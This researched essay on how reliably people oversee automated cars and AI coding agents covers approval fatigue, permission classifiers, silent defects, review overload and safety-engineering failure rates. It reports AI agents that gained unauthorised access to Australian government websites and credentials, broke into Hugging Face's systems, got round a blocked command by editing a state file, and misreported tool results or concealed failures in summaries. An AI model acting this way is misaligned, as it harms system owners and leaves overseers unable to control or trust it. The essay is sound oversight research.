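Carmakers monitor drivers by sensing their hands on the wheel or pointing a camera at their face. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor. The NTSB has asked for better monitoring, federal standards, and changes to Ford's BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers attentive. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the road safety regulator to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems by drivers who had fallen asleep (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026).

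### How long does it take to regain control?

An attentive driver still needs time to take over. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator study in which 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in an automated car that sometimes asked them to take control in non-emergency situations. Half took over within about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and within about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

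People respond faster in an emergency, often within two or three seconds, but they take longer to drive well. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over from the automation, which supports Bainbridge's point that people need time to understand what is going on.

These times are measured from the moment a car asks the driver to take over. A driver using partial automation may get no such request, and must first notice that the car is not slowing down for something ahead. In San Antonio the driver had received alerts about attention but none about the Honda. The laboratory times are therefore closer to a minimum than to what drivers can expect on the road.

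### Could automation still make the total safer?

A worse supervisor does not necessarily mean more accidents. If the automation makes few mistakes, a person who catches only half of them may still be safer than a person driving alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a driver alone would crash in 100 out of every million hazardous situations. The automation fails in only 100 per million ordinary situations, but in 10,000 per million where a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the supervisor catches half of all failures:

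| Situation | How many | Automation fails | Supervisor also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 99 | about 50 |
| Stationary vehicle | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 199 | about 100 |

The total number of crashes is about the same as for the driver alone. Automation halves the crashes in ordinary situations, but a hazard that makes up 1% of all hazards cancels the gain. A slightly more attentive supervisor, or better detection of stationary vehicles, would make the automated car safer overall.

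Partial automation in a modern car should also be compared with a person driving with automatic emergency braking, not with a driver alone. The braking can work while a person drives, just as TPWS does on trains. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that crash avoidance features already prevented. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calls these systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements", and told the hearing on the Ford crashes that drivers using them are much more likely to look at their phones or dashboard screens.

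The same reasoning applies to the Jubilee line. ATO brakes for red signals, so an inattentive operator is much less likely to cause a collision like Ladbroke Grove. That might matter more than operators watching somewhat less well for fallen passengers. But ATP could also brake for red signals with a person driving. What ATO adds is the capacity to run up to 30 trains an hour, which operators driving by hand can't match.

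To settle the question for cars, researchers would need crash rates per mile with the system on and off, for similar drivers on the same roads. Simple comparisons favour automation because people mostly use it on motorways, which are safer than other roads. Researchers should also count crashes that happen shortly after the system switches off or the driver takes over, since automation can fail by handing back control in a dangerous situation. The best test would be to enable the system in a randomly chosen half of a large group of new cars and compare all the crashes in each half, including those that happened while the system was off.

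As with track work, deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a system would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Researchers could settle the question sooner by counting injuries and less serious crashes, if cars recorded them. No federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data in a crash, and the NTSB has asked regulators to require it.

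## Do people stop dangerous AI actions when asked to approve each one?

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one action before an AI agent takes it. The agent shows the proposed action and waits, for an hour if necessary. This makes the reviewer's job easier than that of a driver supervising an automated car, who has to notice a hazard that may appear without warning at 70 mph. The reviewer also doesn't have to search the sky or respond within 12.5 seconds. If people still let dangerous actions through, lack of time cannot be the reason.

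### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. To fix a bug, it may edit several files, install a package, run the tests and upload the result. Nearly all such steps are harmless, but an agent with the same access could delete a database or publish private code. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, therefore has a Manual mode that requires the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

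People get many prompts because the software asks for approval by type of action, even when the danger is slight. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and command, so rerunning tests would produce a prompt just as deleting them would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt. At that pace, 200 prompts would take nearly an hour.

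Fewer actions need approval when an agent works in a sandbox, a confined area of the computer where it can act without asking. Only actions that reach outside the sandbox need approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted someone, which is still about one action in 14.

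### Approval fatigue

People who see hundreds of harmless prompts form the habit of approving them without looking, which is called approval fatigue. They also find ways to stop the prompts. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Claude Code users can write rules that allow certain commands permanently. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used it from the command line had written at least one such rule. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

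OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. One person had permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

These shortcuts sometimes lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 105 of them, the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the problem. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often the shortcuts do harm.

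*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so these approvals should not be read as trust. An agent's developers could easily mistake a long record of approvals for user satisfaction, when many users never read the prompts.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

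Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a second AI model that reviews each proposed action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
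|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the human tester to the classifier raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Even that small gain is less than the testers' 13.6% refusal rate would predict. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six (5%). They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some commands probably looked less dangerous than others to both the testers and the classifier, so the human check was weakest on the commands that the classifier missed, where it was most needed.

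Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is a much steeper fall than Mackworth found among people watching his clock, but it is less certain because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

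Like misses of obvious targets in the laboratory, the many approvals of this clearly dangerous command suggest that the testers were not reading the prompts or did not understand them. The prevalence effect would also have made them more likely to miss the danger, since every other prompt in the session was routine.

### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers leave it running for hours, so the company had a commercial interest in this result. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands matched the classifier's rules. Those rules already cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass deletion and sending internal data to external parties.

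The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. To match the classifier, developers would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. That is a large gap, but this study can't rule out that a personal stake would close it.

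People did considerably better in two smaller experiments by researchers outside the AI companies. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

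| Who reviewed the actions | Share that should have been refused | Refused correctly | Harmless or necessary actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | One prompt in a session | 14% | Not reported |
| 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

People refused bad requests more often when those requests were common and the session was short. That fits the laboratory research, but the studies also differed in their participants and in what counted as a bad request, which may also explain the results. Some of the volunteers' mistakes were hardly their fault, because a conventional prompt left out information they needed. With a redesigned prompt, only 24% of bad requests got through. Some of the actions Yan counted as "overreach" were harmless enough that a person might reasonably welcome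 them. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

So people can do better than 13.6%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the classifier missed would raise detection from 89.0% to 95.6%. But the better results came from people who were only reviewing requests, for about 20 minutes at most, and even they allowed at least two-fifths of the bad ones. A developer approving commands in the middle of a project works in conditions more like those of Anthropic's testers.

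### What users do at their own keyboards

Anthropic reports that real users, who do have a stake in their code, approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate does not by itself show fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They probably do, because a plan is easier to read than a command and comes when the user is still thinking about the task. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different approach. The 39% therefore does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

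Anthropic also compared actual harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model scored each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic checked.

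Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and in March it had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have worked on their live databases in manual mode, and any mistake on those databases would score 7 or more.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which did serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which gives the monitoring more to flag.

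The 2.4% would be too low if the model used as the grader mistook harmful actions for ones the user had requested. Anthropic found that its classifier had usually made this kind of mistake when it missed a dangerous action. It had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, may not be giving it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

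Some commands in manual sessions may also have run without anyone being asked to approve them, because rules that allow every Python program still apply in manual mode. At best, the comparison is between auto mode and manual mode as people actually use it. A company choosing a default setting needs that comparison, but it provides little information about someone who reads every prompt.

### How often does the classifier block harmless work?

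Anthropic's article gives no rate of wrongful blocks for the test with the 1,053 commands, so the 89% is only half of the result. In March, the company published both rates for an earlier version of the classifier, and they show a tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and blocking safe ones.

It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first flagged, reasoning step by step. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk the classifier into approving something. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

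| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage in effect makes the criterion stricter. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused some of the 52 actions at the time.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are mistaken even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be wrong. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Wrongful blocks alone could account for that figure, since a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10%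 chance of at least one.

These false alarms are much less disruptive than a lookout's, because the work does not have to stop. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and tries another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Tests by outsiders and a rival

The classifier did far worse in a test designed to be hard for it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, or the damage a mistake could do, was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

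This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, since programmers can normally undo them. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents sometimes got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. But among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

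Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary work mostly isn't. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then, for example by giving it information about whether a command would discard unsaved work. A person might also do badly on ambiguous requests, but users have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant.

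OpenAI's figures resemble Anthropic's. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent decides whether to allow actions that would leave the sandbox. It approved 713 of the 720 such actions in OpenAI's sample. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer route four times and asked the user three times, so a person would have faced three prompts instead of 720. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

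OpenAI also has an interest in the result, and it did not report how people did on the same cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer does not guarantee security. The reviewer also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### When the decision comes back to the person

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. But the company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it had called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in that setting.

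This advice seems to conflict with a study in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two are compatible if people who deliberately check a few important changes do much better than people clicking through a long session. That is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

A classifier does not remove the person entirely, because the agent may respond to a block by asking the user for permission. Yan's experiment included a similar arrangement, in which an AI model reviewed the 18 actions, let eight run and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 people in this group had fewer prompts to read, but they still approved 46% of those seven actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The difference could be due to chance.

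Excluding the popular call to the airport, participants who had the model's help approved 40% of the remaining overreach. The model had correctly flagged all of these actions, but flagging an action didn't stop it if the participant pressed "allow". Participants still reported a high sense of control, whether they reviewed every action or only those the model referred to them.

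## What happens when the reviewer cannot see the danger?

Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command in front of them and could have refused it if they had read it. Often the danger is harder for a reviewer to see. An agent's code can pass every test and still be wrong, and its summary of an hour's work can leave out the step that caused the damage. An agent may also take more actions than anyone could review, or act on a system that nobody is watching.

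### Faults that show no symptom

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and was wrong but passed the checks in the other two, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had planted all the defects, and had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

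One task was to add up members' charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who had paid $30 and got it all back still had a total of $30. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not reveal this. To find the error, a participant had to test a charge with an equal refund or read the code.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, so the average depends heavily on which defects were tested.

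The researchers traced what each participant did before handing in the code, which shows where the 43 misses came from:

| What the participant did | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a particular fault, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
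| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

Most of these participants did check the work, whereas Anthropic's testers may have been clicking without reading. More than half of the misses came from checks too general to expose the fault, such as asking the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for.

### Why were people so sure?

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. Their ratings averaged about 4.25 when they had fixed a silent defect and 4.05 when they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant gave a 4 or a 5.

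Participants' confidence did not reflect whether they had detected the error, because they saw much the same evidence as they would have with correct code. The checks passed and the example worked. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". To doubt the code, the participant would have needed to know that the tests were weak, and someone who knew that could have written better tests.

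Ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may make people feel they have been thorough.

Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those they didn't fix. Some of that time must have gone on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

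Between the two halves of the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, they aimed more of their checks at what could go wrong in that particular task, though they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed.

Practice may explain some of the improvement, but participants had also learned that the tasks contained traps. Someone using an agent at work rarely gets such a clear warning, and real code is unlikely to contain a silent defect in one task out of three. Both differences suggest that 39% is optimistic. However, one participant described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would check important work more carefully.

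Software may also be one of the easier fields to review. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that programs can test software automatically and that its errors surface quickly. In law, only a qualified person can tell whether an agent's work is sound. There may be no correct answer to check a long-term plan against, and an early mistake affects every later step.

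### A summary that leaves out the harmful step

People supervising an agent often read its own account of what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misreported the results of their tools or wrote reports that concealed failures. It also cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. It is a position paper and does not measure how often any of this happens, but a reviewer who relies on the agent's account may miss the failures it conceals.

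Suppose that a summary reads the same whether or not the agent deleted a file along the way. In terms of signal detection, the bell curves for harmful and harmless summaries then lie exactly on top of each other, so d′ is zero. The formulas used earlier for the lookout reduce to:

share of harmful summaries rejected = share of harmless summaries rejected = 1 − Φ(c)

When harmful and harmless summaries look alike, a reviewer who rejects 3% of all summaries will catch 3% of the harmful ones. To catch 90%, the reviewer would have to reject 90% of the harmless ones too. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower criterion, c, but sensitivity, d′, remains zero. Sensitivity rises only when the reviewer looks at other evidence, such as a list of the commands that ran or a comparison of the files before and after.

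Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer can read it for signs of trouble. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always reflect what led to the action. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last. When several agents work together, their messages to each other can also drift into forms that people cannot follow.

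### More work than anyone can read

A reviewer can miss a danger by never opening the file that contains it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month.

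A colleague normally reviews each change before it joins the main code. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes in early 2025:

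| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, although the reviewers did not become lazier. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and the company's reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more changes than before.

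A reviewer who approves a simple change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also did not single out AI-written code for a lighter check. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and drew slightly more comments. The pressure on reviewers seems to have affected all the changes awaiting review.

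AI reviewers probably checked most of the changes that no person reviewed, because they covered 84% of all changes by the end, up from 19%. They might be better at the job than a hurried colleague, as Anthropic's classifier was with dangerous commands, but He and colleagues did not measure what the AI reviewers caught.

By the company's own measures, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up repairs did not jump. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but poor evidence about silent defects, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have seen a smaller rise in output and less strain on reviewers.

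Reid and colleagues describe this kind of human oversight as saturating. At 16 seconds a prompt, the median in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, one person can answer 225 prompts an hour. If agents send 300 an hour, the queue grows by 75 every hour. After eight hours, 600 prompts are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two and a half hours for an answer. Even a conscientious reviewer must then skim, skip some prompts or hold up the work.

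### Actions that nobody was watching

In June 2026, during an internal run, an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had difficulty getting the information and then gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics website. The site held totals rather than patients' records.

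Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show how long people took to find out:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The model accessed the files |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site |
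| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff saw the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the site offline |

OpenAI found the incident while searching the records of billions of earlier runs. It had begun that search because of another incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

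The delay was about a week for Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks for the Australian agency, perhaps because Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, while the agency apparently noticed nothing until it read OpenAI's email. Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and the known delays probably understate the problem because they leave out incidents that remain undiscovered.

Incidents accumulate until someone finds one, and the expected number is the rate at which they happen multiplied by the time detection takes. If agents did something of this kind once a week, a 54-day delay would allow about eight incidents before anyone learned of the first, and a seven-day delay would allow one. OpenAI's review eventually found unauthorised access at four Australian government bodies.

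Even after people notice an incident, they still have to find out what happened. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, A News reports, the company listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and admits that the company should have handled its response better.

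Approval prompts could not have covered activity on this scale. If each of a billion runs had produced just one prompt, a person answering one every 16 seconds without sleep would have needed about 500 years.

### How far does the comparison with a lookout hold?

Rarity affects both jobs in much the same way, and a visible failure seems to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller, but Wolfe's work on baggage searches gives reason to expect a drop.

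Habit is similar too, since a reviewer approves one harmless change after another much as a train driver cancels the AWS horn.

A poor view can also produce false confidence in either setting. The participants who rated their faulty code 4 or 5 out of 5 made much the same mistake as the helicopter instructor over the Potomac. They looked, saw something that matched what they expected, and stopped looking.

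The comparison between a reviewer and a railway lookout no longer holds once the hazard is on its way. A train keeps coming if the lookout falls asleep, but an agent's action waits for the reviewer's approval. An approval prompt is therefore fail-safe in a way that a lookout is not, at least until approval fatigue leads the reviewer to approve actions without checking them.

Unlike a lookout watching for trains, the reviewer has also usually asked for the work. This helps the reviewer recognise an action unrelated to the request, but gives them a reason to favour approval. A programmer who approves a change gets a finished feature, while a lookout gains nothing by missing a train and may be in its path.

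The reviewer's greatest advantage over a lookout is having records. A lookout cannot replay the last hour to see whether a train went by unannounced, but OpenAI could search in August for what its models had done in June. Late discovery helps when people can undo the harm, as they often can with faulty code, but it helps much less after an agent has published private data or deleted the only copy of a file. A company must also keep the records and have a reason to search them. OpenAI searched its records because of a break-in at another company.

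The reviewer's job is harder than the lookout's because a reviewer can see evidence of a defect without recognizing it, whereas anyone who looks at an approaching train knows what it is. Five of the silent defects survived even though the participant had produced output that revealed them. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Rest breaks and fewer distractions might help a reviewer who has stopped reading, but they will not help one who doesn't know which test to run.

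### What must an overseer be able to notice?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. These duties take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Most coding agents would not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not normally cover the reviews that He and colleagues studied.

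A silent defect looks like correct work until somebody runs the right test, so an overseer could monitor the system exactly as its maker intended and still miss the fault. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues object that oversight rules of this kind set out what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

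The Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, before anyone acts on it. A second person helps if the first was careless, but two people looking at the same misleading picture are likely to make the same mistake.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. A regulator could read the word "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers notice problems in practice, but a company could argue that it had complied by providing a clear display, some training and a stop button.

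## When can a human check be counted on?

The AI Act doesn't specify how often an overseer must succeed. But engineers who design chemical plants decide whether a plant needs another safeguard by multiplying the failure rates of the ones it has, so if one of those safeguards is a person, they need a failure rate for that person.

Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses it for safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year. In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes one failure in ten for an operator who must respond to an alarm in a well-designed system. A company that takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, may be able to claim one in a hundred, but nothing better.

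A company that claims the response to an alarm will fail less than one time in ten must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. The alarm must be independent of the equipment that runs the plant, easy to tell from other alarms, and visible for as long as the problem lasts. The operator needs a simple written response that is always the same, and training in it. The company must also state how well it expects the operator to perform and verify that performance.

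The one-in-ten failure rate for a human check is a planning assumption, not a measured average. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that cuts risk by a factor of ten or less as "low integrity", but gives no figure for the operator's own reliability. Pilots with a TCAS alert came fairly close to one in ten, missing 14% of the aircraft that flew past them. Anthropic's testers did much worse, approving 86% of the dangerous commands.

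An automatic trip, which shuts a process down when a measurement passes a limit, can do better. But it can also break without anyone noticing, because it has nothing to do until there is an emergency. Its figure therefore depends on how often engineers test it. If it breaks at a steady rate and every test finds the fault, then:

probability of failure on demand ≈ breakdowns per year × years between tests ÷ 2

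An automatic trip that breaks once in 50 years on average has a 1% chance of failing when needed if engineers test it every year, and about a 4% chance if they test it every four years. The nearest equivalent to this testing for a person is a drill, but BNSF's tests of the lookout at Edgemont had never covered spotting a train.

### Multiplying the safeguards

Layers of protection analysis combines these figures. The engineer picks one accident, estimates how often something happens that could start it, and multiplies by the failure probability of each safeguard in the way:

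accidents per year = dangerous demands per year × first failure probability × second failure probability × …

If the answer is higher than the company or regulator will tolerate, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

Suppose that a tank threatens to overflow once a year. An operator who hears a high-level alarm can close the valve, and fails one time in ten. A trip can also close it, and fails one time in a hundred. The multiplication is valid only if one failure makes the other no more likely. If the alarm and the trip take their readings from the same sensor, a broken sensor disables both. The last row of the table assumes that the sensor causes half of the trip's failures:

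| Safeguards | Chance that the tank overflows on a demand | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10% | 10 years |
| Trip alone | 1% | 100 years |
| Both, independent | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| Both, sharing a sensor | 0.55% | about 180 years |

When the operator and the trip rely on the same sensor, adding the operator reduces the number of overflows by less than half. Training would not help much, since even an operator who never made a mistake would only lengthen the interval between overflows to 200 years. An engineer who assumed that the operator and the trip fail independently would think the plant more than five times safer than it is.

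In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the operators' alarms relied on it, so none of them sounded. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position.

People are especially hard to count as a separate layer of protection, because the operator who answers the alarms usually runs the process too. Someone who has opened the wrong valve may well dismiss the alarm that follows. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), then HSE's research arm, wrote that showing an operator's tasks to be independent of one another is "problematic". The same difficulty arose over the Potomac, where the controller checked the helicopter's separation by asking its instructor, who had probably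 picked the wrong light.

### Half an hour to think

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically in any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that the plant's safety should not depend on anything the operators do in that time. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing 30 minutes before relying on operator actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site. Western European regulators count the time from the start of the fault, while ONR counts it from when the operators learn of the fault.

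ONR's test for a manual action amounts to this:

30 minutes (or the time needed to understand the fault, if longer) + time to act < deadline

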